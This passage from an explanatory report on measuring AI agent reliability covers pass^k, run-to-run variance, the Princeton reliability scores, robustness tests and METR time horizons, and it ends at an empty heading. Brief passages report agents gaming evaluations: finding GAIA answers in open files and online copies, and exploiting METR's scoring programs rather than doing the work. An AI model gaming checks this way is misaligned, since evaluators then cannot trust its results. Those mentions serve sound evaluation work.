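A simulated customer can make mistakes that no agent could overcome. Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each conversation in a sample and mark the customer's errors. Of the airline conversations, 47 percent contained an error and 13 percent contained one serious enough to make the task impossible. For the shop conversations, the figures were 40 and 12 percent.

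Pass^k magnifies these errors when they occur at random. If 12 percent of trials are impossible, a perfect agent then has a pass^4 of 60 percent and a pass^8 of 36 percent. If the errors always affect the same tasks, the perfect agent gets 88 percent at any k. Either way, the simulated customer causes some of the failures that seem to be the agent's. The telephone tasks had fewer such problems, with an error in 16 percent of conversations and a critical error in 6 percent. Customers in these tasks use a simulated phone with a fixed set of functions, so they have less to make up. More recent runs scored 99 percent on the telephone tasks, which implies that critical errors were very rare in those runs.

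The customer's personality may matter too. In some telephone tasks the customer is easy, a patient office worker who is used to phones. In others the customer is hard, an anxious retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. Agents generally did better with the easy customer. When the customer had no described personality, they did about as badly as with the hard one, or worse. But each task had only one personality, assigned at random, so some of these differences may come from the tasks themselves.

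Taking the customer away has a larger effect. When the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone directly, pass^1 rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. Much of the difficulty is therefore in guiding another party through the work. Changing the model that plays the customer can matter nearly as much. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, one agent's score varied by 16 points across seven simulators. Steel.dev, which collects τ-bench scores from different sources, warns that the simulator and the number of trials can both change pass^k. Two published scores are comparable only if they come from tests with the same simulator and number of trials.

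### How much identical runs differ

Coding benchmarks have no simulated customer, so they isolate the agent's own randomness better. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on the same 500 software issues. They used each program's own tests to check whether an issue was solved. Depending on the combination, the share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points across the ten runs.

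Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce this variation, although runs diverged later. Two runs of one coding model, DeepSWE-preview, typically first differed at the fifth token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In the simpler harness, the model also solved fewer issues at temperature zero, 20.4 percent compared with 31.4 percent at its normal temperature.

One pair of runs shows how a small difference can decide the outcome. The agent had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. Both runs were at temperature zero, and their first 93 tokens were identical. Then the agent planned to search for the relevant code in one run, and to check the source code using the command line in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory,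 found the right place and solved the issue.

The repeated runs also give pass^5. In the more elaborate harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. A stronger model, Devstral-2, scored 63.5, 76.2 and 49.1 percent on the same measures in the simpler harness. If all issues were equally hard, the pass^5 scores would have been about 0.5 and 10 percent. They were higher because, as in the shop, each agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others only some of the time. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points. The paper's introduction wrongly gives this figure as the largest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic scores, pass@5 and pass^5, but that gap is 37 points for DeepSWE-preview.

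Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run of each agent. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same unchanged agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. The number of runs that each agent needs is roughly

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between rounds and δ is the improvement, both in percentage points. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. Rounded up, it reproduces the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend:

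| Improvement to detect | Runs if σ = 0.7 | Runs if σ = 1.5 | Runs if σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single-run gain of 10 points is probably real, but a gain of 2 points is only weak evidence of improvement. Smaller benchmarks need more caution because variation between rounds is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. A σ of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 4.7 points on 50 similar tasks, the size of the original airline benchmark. These calculations cover only luck between runs, so an agent that is better on these 500 issues could still be no better on other software.

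### Longer tasks

The shop and airline tasks would take a person minutes, and most of the fixes in the coding study are fairly small. *Beyond pass@1* extends repeated testing to longer work. Its 396 tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing. They are grouped by how long they would take a person, with 33 tasks for each combination of field and length. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

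The paper proposes four metrics:

- The reliability decay curve gives pass^k for each band of task length.
- The variance amplification factor is the variance in success rates across long tasks, divided by the variance across short ones.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. Each task has three to six parts with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the parts that the agent completed correctly.
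- The meltdown onset point is the step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes disordered, according to a measure of entropy explained below.

The next table gives the average results in the plain harness. The rows for the three fields show the graceful degradation score, and the last row shows pass@1.

| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
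| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| All fields, pass@1 | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Performance fell sharply on longer software tasks but hardly at all on longer document tasks, probably because software tasks need more tool calls. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The limits of 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens per run may also have contributed to the decline, since long tasks are more likely to reach them.

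The paper defines the decay curve with pass^k but plots pass@1. The published curves therefore show that agents succeed less often on long tasks, which is a weaker finding than a drop in consistency. The three runs per task would have been enough to report pass^3.

The paper also concludes that success falls faster than it would over a chain of independent steps. For the model Qwen3 30B, it predicts a success rate of 33 percent on long tasks, assuming they are about four times as long as short ones, and observes 22 percent. But by the benchmark's definition, long tasks take a person at least six times as long as short ones. Using six lowers the prediction to 19 percent, slightly below the observed rate. Average success also didn't fall between the two longest task-length bands.

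The variance amplification factor mostly restates the average scores. Four strong models had values between 2.4 and 2.6, and the other six had values below 1.3. *Beyond pass@1* calls a high value a sign of capability and advises choosing models that have one. But variance is low when most tasks succeed, and it rises as the average falls towards 50 percent. If m is the average, dividing m × (1 − m) for long tasks by the same quantity for short tasks gives 2.2 for DeepSeek V3, close to its reported 2.5, and exactly the reported 1.26 for Qwen3 32B. The factor also compares different tasks with each other, so it can't show whether repeated runs of the same task become less predictable.

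A more basic problem with the meltdown measure is that it penalizes agents for using a variety of tools. It looks at five tool calls at a time and calculates the entropy of the mix of tools, which is zero if all five calls use the same tool and highest if they all use different ones. It records a meltdown when entropy rises above 1.711 bits, which happens exactly when the five calls use at least four different tools. Listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running a test would be recorded as a meltdown, but getting stuck repeating the same call would not. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks, 19 and 13 percent, and also the highest graceful degradation scores. The paper attributes this to ambitious strategies that get out of control, but a simpler explanation is that good agents use more tools.

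Rankings changed between short and long tasks, but less than the paper suggests. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest, as its pass@1 dropped from 94.9 to 66.7 percent. But the same four models led at both lengths, and on short tasks they were only 2 points apart, too close to rank. Across all ten models, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.8. The changes can still matter to a buyer. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.8 and 74.7 percent on short tasks, but on the longest tasks Llama scored 54.5 percent and Qwen3 34.3 percent.

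Giving the agents a notepad for recording key facts did not help any of the ten models on long tasks, and Kimi K2.5's graceful degradation score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The notes took up steps and filled the model's input. In an early trial of the benchmark, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15 percent.

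*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures task length in steps instead of human time. Across 10,664 runs on three kinds of generated task, how quickly success fell with length depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. The paper warns that an agent with a comfortable score at 8 steps may score close to zero at 32. For example, if an agent has a 95 percent chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from errors, its success rate falls from 66 percent at 8 steps to 19 percent at 32. The paper therefore recommends fitting a curve to results at several lengths before approving an agent for longer work.

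### Repeats under fixed conditions

τ-bench restores the same database before every trial and keeps the tools, the policy and the customer's instructions unchanged. Only the course of the conversation varies. Its pass^8 is therefore a good measure of how often chance alone makes an agent fail at a task it can do. It gives no estimate of how the agent would perform after the shop rewrote its returns policy or a tool began to return errors. The coding study has a similar limit. Both of its harnesses kept the full history of each run, whereas many commercial products shorten the history as it grows, and Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect of this on consistency to later work.

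Sierra tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI as part of the third version of τ-bench. The agents completed between 31 and 51 percent of tasks with clean audio and no interruptions, but between 26 and 38 percent with accents, background noise, a poor connection and callers who interrupted. Often the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, could not verify the caller, and failed at everything that followed. Repeating the clean calls would not have exposed this weakness, because an agent that fails on every noisy call can have the same pass^8 on clean audio as one that handles noise well.

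## Experiments that change the conditions

Experimenters test whether an agent depends on a particular phrasing or data format by having it attempt a set of tasks as written, and then again after changing the wording, the tools, the environment or the agent's own setup. If the success rate falls by more than chance would explain, the original score depended partly on those details.

### Princeton's four scores

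At Princeton University, Rabanser and colleagues scored agents on four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Property | How they tested it | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times without changing anything | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | Ran the tasks again with reworded requests, changed data formats or tool faults | A₁/A₀, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | 1 − the average of (c − y)² |
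| Safety | Had a language model check the record of each run for broken rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations) |

Here p is the share of a task's trials that succeed. A₀ is the agent's average success under the original conditions, and A₁ is its average after the change. The agent's stated confidence is c, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

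Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcome consistency, the formula in the first row, makes up a third of the consistency score. The other two thirds measure how similar the agent's actions are from run to run and how much its costs and running time vary. Outcome consistency therefore has a weight of one ninth in overall reliability, so raising it from 0.6 to 1 would add only 0.04 to the overall score.

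Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known faults and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

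### How an agent can score well by always failing

The outcomes of a task with success rate p have a variance of p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of (2p − 1)². Over five trials, an agent scores 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four or one, and 0.04 for three or two. Pass^5 gives credit only for five successes.

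Averaged over tasks, the formula can also be written as

consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2)

so an agent scores well whenever pass^1 and pass^2 are close together, whether both are high or both are low. Princeton HAL gives an outcome consistency of 0.84 both to an agent that answers 68.5 percent of GAIA questions correctly and to one that answers 12.9 percent. Their pass^2 scores are roughly 64 and 8 percent, after a small correction for the number of trials. (An agent with an even chance of success has a true consistency of 0, but averages 0.2 when a tester runs each task only five times.)

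The weaker agent appears to be Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. It shows the same effect on τ-bench, with 20.5 percent accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. Rabanser and colleagues designed the consistency score to measure regularity separately from ability, so a buyer who wants dependable success needs to read it alongside accuracy, or use pass^k.

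The first version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task whose trials had mixed outcomes. Four readers noticed the error. The figures here use the corrected version from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public page with the latest results.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. They report that the pattern held when they added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

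This comparison is less informative than it looks because the two scores have very different ranges. On the tracker, accuracy runs from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the weakest agent gets 0.69, mainly because it fails consistently and nearly every agent scores close to 1 on robustness. A small rise in overall reliability can therefore cover a large part of its range.

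The reliability score also depends on accuracy, although its designers intended the two to be independent. An agent that always reports 90 percent confidence gets a predictability score of 0.51 if it succeeds 40 percent of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80 percent of the time, even though it is no better at telling its successes from its failures. That increase alone would add 0.11 to overall reliability. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.9, mainly because of predictability.

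Outcome consistency is a better test of the claim, and it supports the finding, since its correlation with accuracy is only about 0.4. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8 percent of GAIA questions correctly, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. Its pass^2 was therefore about 50 percent, so after one correct answer it had about an 80 percent chance of getting the same question right again. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that more capable models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. They also found that agents used much the same mix of actions in each run but in a different order.

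Consistency also depends on the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. The τ-bench airline tasks have a limited set of tools and one correct final state, while on a GAIA question the agent may visit different websites on different runs.

Newer models are more predictable in that their confidence is closer to their average success rate, but many models' confidence still doesn't separate the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong. The tracker measures this by pairing successes with failures and checking how often the agent was more confident about the success. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and the most accurate agent on the tracker scores only 54 percent. An operator could not safely use that agent's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person.

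*New Paper*, an essay that announced the study, called predictability the weakest property across the board. On the current tracker, however, five of the six agents with the highest overall reliability score lower on consistency than on predictability. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but consistency is now at least as great a weakness as predictability for the leading models.

Safety improved more clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in about 64 percent of its τ-bench tasks, while the newest models seldom broke any. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violations. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents broke rules, so these rates are less certain than the success rates.

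The group also found that its GAIA setup had given agents three ways to find the correct answers. The answer was in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and copies of the answers were available online. An agent that looks up the answer seems accurate and consistent. The group blocked all three before publishing the final results.

The tracker includes no model released after May 2026, so it doesn't show whether the finding holds for models of late 2026. According to Princeton University's *HAL* page, the group has also paused adding new models to its main agent leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra's perfectly consistent results on one group of DMAIC-Bench tasks are some evidence against the finding, but they cover too few tasks to show that the gap has closed.

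### Rewording hurts more than broken tools

To test robustness to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One version reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The new versions were supposed to keep all the information needed for the task.

Most agents lost some accuracy on GAIA when the questions were reworded, and the losses varied widely. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept 77 percent of its original success rate, falling from 68.5 percent to about 53 percent, while another agent kept 96 percent. Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, probably because the airline's tools allow only a few sensible actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to start a different search.

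Changes to data formats, such as renaming flight_number to flightNumber or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM, had little effect. The test software translated renamed inputs back to their original names, so an agent only had to follow the new description. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small part of the changes agents will meet in use.

Agents also seemed to cope well with broken tools, but the test exposed them to few errors. The software selected 20 percent of tool calls for a fault such as a timeout. According to the published pseudocode, it then made up to three recovery attempts, with success chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, and returned an error only if all three failed. That happens 10.5 percent of the time, so about 2 percent of all calls returned an error to the agent. An agent that made ten calls would see an error in about one run in five. These results don't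 show that an agent can manage an unreliable service.

Gupta combined rewording and faults in one experiment with 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, attempted the tasks with three levels of rewording. The lightest changes replaced words with synonyms or altered date formats. The heaviest also added irrelevant details and had the user correct the request partway through.

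Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9 percent of trials with the original wording and 88.1 percent with the heaviest rewording. GPT-4o fell by about 6 points, to 88.8 percent. One chart labels the Gemini figures pass^2, but they match 155 and 141 successes in 160 single trials, so they are pass@1. Gemini's drop is larger than luck between trials would usually produce. But each task accounts for eight of the 160 trials, so two tasks that rewording made impossible could explain the whole drop. A test with more tasks would show whether the weakness is general.

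The evidence on faults is less clear. Gupta reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 percentage points for the simpler of two agent designs and by 10 points for the one that reflected on its mistakes. But in a separate test with the same fault setting, agents facing a mixture of faults succeeded 96.25 percent of the time, almost the same as the rate with the original wording. Gupta also concludes that rate limits, which restrict how often an agent may call a tool, reduce success the most, because agents succeeded 93.75 percent of the time with rate-limit errors and 98.75 percent with timeouts. That difference is only four trials in 80 and could easily be chance. With rewording and faults together, success fell to about 84 percent.

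### Which changes help a desktop agent succeed every time

The Princeton and ReliabilityBench scores compare average success before and after a change, so they can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the average stays the same. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing results task by task. They ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, and looked separately at three possible causes of unreliable results: randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plans an agent chose.

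Their first statistical test, McNemar's, counts a task as solved only if all three trials succeed. If a change gains b such tasks and loses c, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If a change gains 30 tasks and loses 10, the statistic is 10, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If it gains 110 and loses 90, the net gain is still 20, but the statistic is only 2. A difference of 20 could be luck when so many tasks change in both directions. The second test, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, compares the number of successes on each task, so it can detect an improvement from one success in three attempts to two.

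To test the effect of randomness, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used three smaller models whose token selection they could fully control. They set the temperature to zero and removed the numerical differences that arise when a server processes requests in varying groups. Pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a Qwen model. Each model still succeeded on fewer tasks in all three trials than in an average single trial, so random token selection was not the only cause of inconsistency. Making each agent reuse one plan, written before it started, recovered most of Qwen's loss but did not consistently improve on ordinary random sampling.

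The larger models took part in the other experiments. The table gives their pass^3 scores.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the three trials | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
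| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan revised after more runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions significantly increased the number of tasks that GPT-5 and Claude solved every time. GPT-5 gained 48 more of these tasks than it lost. Dividing pass^3 by pass^1 gives the chance that two further trials succeed after a first success. This rose from 79 to 85 percent for GPT-5 and from 87 to 92 percent for Claude, so both became more consistent as well as more successful. Kimi also succeeded more often on average, but its ratio stayed at about 70 percent.

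Retries with specific feedback gave the highest pass^3 for Claude and Kimi, but these scores aren't directly comparable with the others because one trial could include six attempts. In the fairer comparison, between the two kinds of retry, feedback raised Kimi's score by 14 points more than retrying alone, and Claude's by 4. Explaining what went wrong evidently helps more than another attempt, especially for a weaker agent.

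Plans based on earlier runs had mixed effects. A language model read the records of successful and failed runs and wrote plans for the next ones. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved significantly more tasks in every run than it had with clear instructions alone. Kimi's improvement was significant after the first round but not after the second. Claude did significantly worse after the first round, then recovered most of the loss. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude often works by writing code, which changes files without any sign on the screen, and that the model writing the plans overlooked these changes.

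An operator would probably see smaller gains from any of these measures. The researchers used the benchmark's grading programs to write the clearer instructions and choose the feedback, and they told the planning system which runs had succeeded. A company using an agent for new work has no such grading programs, although it can often state its requirements more precisely or let the agent ask questions.

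### Can training make success regular?

Developers might also improve consistency by training the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this mostly makes models more consistent on problems they could already solve occasionally.

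The researchers compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem in some tests. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt (pass@1), but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

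The success rates on individual problems explain how both can happen. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems with success rates near 100 percent and fewer with rates of 10 or 20 percent. But it also had more problems that it never solved. An invented example with two problems shows the effect on each metric:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
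|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 35% | 78% | 0.8% | 0.34 |
| After training | 0% | 95% | 47.5% | 50% | 33% | 0.91 |

The model's pass^8 has risen considerably, and its pass@8 has fallen. This is a good trade unless someone can check many attempts and keep one that works. Princeton's outcome consistency rises on both problems, including the one the model can no longer solve.

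The model may lose problems because it learns only from its own answers. Yue and colleagues generated eight answers per problem in their controlled training runs. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has only a 34 percent chance of getting at least one of the eight right, so most rounds on that problem contain no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied. Raising the temperature to restore variety helped slightly, but the trained model still trailed the original at large k. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its success rate at every k.

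With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics questions, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, so lucky guesses don't explain most of its successes there. The programming results are also hard to attribute to guessing, because a solution had to pass a set of tests.

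Training usually rewards each success separately, which already encourages consistency because the average reward is highest when every attempt succeeds. A developer could target pass^k more directly by giving a reward only when all k attempts at a problem succeed. If p is the success rate on a problem, the slope of p^k is k·p^(k−1). With k = 8, a small improvement at a 90 percent success rate would therefore raise the expected reward about 60 times as much as the same improvement at 50 percent. Training would then concentrate on the last few failures on problems the agent almost always solves and largely ignore harder problems.

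Yue and colleagues tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, working alone on problems with a single checkable answer. Agents also have to respond to users and tools, and Yue and colleagues suggest that training with repeated interaction, or on a larger scale, might teach models new strategies. Rabanser and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about agents. They found that models built for extended reasoning, which developers commonly train with reinforcement learning, were generally more reliable than others but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Rabanser and colleagues think consistency may have improved so little because developers have not made it a training target, though they note that companies keep the details of their training private.

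## Curves fitted to task length: the 80 percent horizon

A score from repeated trials depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains. METR computes its time horizons from tasks that take humans between a few seconds and about 30 hours. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same runs, so the 80% horizon needs no extra testing.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR hires software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to Nguyen and Fithian, people usually make about four attempts at each task. METR leaves out the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR used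 an expert's estimate because it had no usable times, for instance because too few people succeeded.

According to METR, the agent then attempts every task six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the original data had about eight runs per task. A program scores each result. METR also searches for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and human reviewers decide whether to change those scores.

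METR next fits a logistic curve for each agent:

logit(p) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the agent's predicted success rate, and logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number a sets the agent's overall success rate. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of t multiplies the odds by e^(−b). With a b of 0.6, for example, an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks will succeed on about 69 percent of two-hour tasks. Many of METR's tasks are variations on one another, so the fit gives less weight to each task in a large family.

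Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = 2^((a − logit(p))/b)

At a success rate of 50 percent, logit(p) is zero. At 80 percent it is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. The 50 percent horizon is therefore 2^(1.386/b) times as long as the 80 percent horizon, where b is the amount logit(p) falls each time task length doubles. If b is 0.6, the 50 percent horizon is about five times as long. A flatter curve has a smaller b, which widens the gap.

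### From seven months to under four

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long and grew at a similar rate. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

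In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that with the new tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Estimates for individual models moved much more, although the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small part to new testing software.

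The newest estimates are from 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. If the fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours.

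These horizons cover work that can be checked by a program or against a clear standard. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Horizons on ordinary company work may be far shorter than those on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam calculates that 80% horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work.

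### The choice of curve at 99 percent

A 99% horizon depends on the type of curve fitted, as Ord found with METR's data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the table compares METR's logistic curve with two of the hazard models described earlier. The logistic curve has a fivefold gap between the two published horizons.

| Curve | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 10 hours | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 52 seconds |
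| Logistic, fivefold gap | 10 hours | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Weibull, fivefold gap | 10 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves have identical horizons at 50 and 80 percent. At 99.9 percent, the logistic horizon is more than three times as long as the Weibull horizon, and the constant-hazard horizon is more than 15 times as long as the Weibull horizon. The two published horizons are therefore not enough to work out the 99.9 percent horizon.

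The differences come from how fast the failure rate falls as tasks get shorter. At high success rates, halving the length of a task cuts the failure rate by about 50 percent under a constant hazard, 45 percent under this logistic curve and 39 percent under this Weibull. The curves differ little after one halving, but the differences compound over the eight to eleven halvings it takes to go from 20 percent failures to 0.1 percent.

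These differences would matter to a company that gives the agent many short jobs. METR treats a thousand separate one-minute jobs as a one-minute task done a thousand times, not as one long task. The agent in the table would fail about one of the thousand under the constant hazard, four under the logistic curve and eight under the Weibull. If the jobs were invoices, the company might accept one wrong invoice in a thousand without checking the agent's work, but not eight.

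All three curves also assume that success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter, which may be false. If 2 percent of runs fail at every length because of faulty tasks or server errors, the agent never reaches 99 percent success and so has no 99 percent horizon, but a fitted curve would still give one.

The type of curve matters less for forecasts of when agents will reach a given standard. Suppose horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape. Under the logistic curve, agents would manage 10-hour tasks at 80 percent success about 8 months after they first managed them at 50 percent, and at 99 percent after about 28 months. With a constant hazard, they would reach 99 percent after about 22 months. The two forecasts differ by only about six months because a threefold difference in the horizon is less than two doublings. Both depend on the curves keeping their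 shape, which nobody has been able to check at 99 percent.

### Is the 80 percent horizon new information?

If every agent's curve has the same slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent. Both thresholds then give the same ranking and the same doubling time. The 80% horizon would still help an operator decide which tasks to hand over, but it couldn't show that one agent was more dependable than another with the same 50% horizon.

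Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models to compare curves that share one slope with METR's curves, whose slopes are fitted separately. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted curves to four groups and predicted results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. The shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. METR's own study of its modelling assumptions had already found that a shared slope predicted better on two common measures of accuracy.

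Three of the 12 measures test the 80% horizon directly. They give a penalty of 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the predicted horizon and 0.2 points for each success on a longer one. If an agent has exactly an 80% chance of success on a task, the expected penalty is 0.16 points on either side of the horizon. The expected total is therefore lowest when the predicted horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The shared slope did better on all three measures, and the only one of the 12 on which it did worse was a measure of the 50% horizon. A fixed fraction of an agent's 50% horizon would therefore have predicted which tasks it would complete 80% of the time better than the 80% horizon from its own curve.

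The test shows that differences between the published 80% horizons, beyond those already visible at 50%, were mostly noise. It doesn't prove that all agents have the same slope. With only 228 tasks, each agent's slope is hard to estimate, and errors in 26 separate estimates can hurt predictions more than ignoring small real differences does. Training an agent specifically for consistency might also change its slope.

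Nguyen and Fithian's own models predicted better still, beating the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. These models replace log₂(t) with a flexible curve, shared by all agents, that converts task length into difficulty. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily below and above that range. Each agent has only one number for its ability, so the 80% horizon still follows from the 50% horizon, but the ratio between them now depends on where they fall on the curve. In the flat stretch, tasks have to be much shorter before they become noticeably easier, which widens the gap between the two horizons. Two agents can therefore have different gaps even if neither is more consistent than the other.

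The improvement was largest for older agents, those with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the logistic curve and the two new models gave nearly the same predictions.

### Gaps reported for individual models

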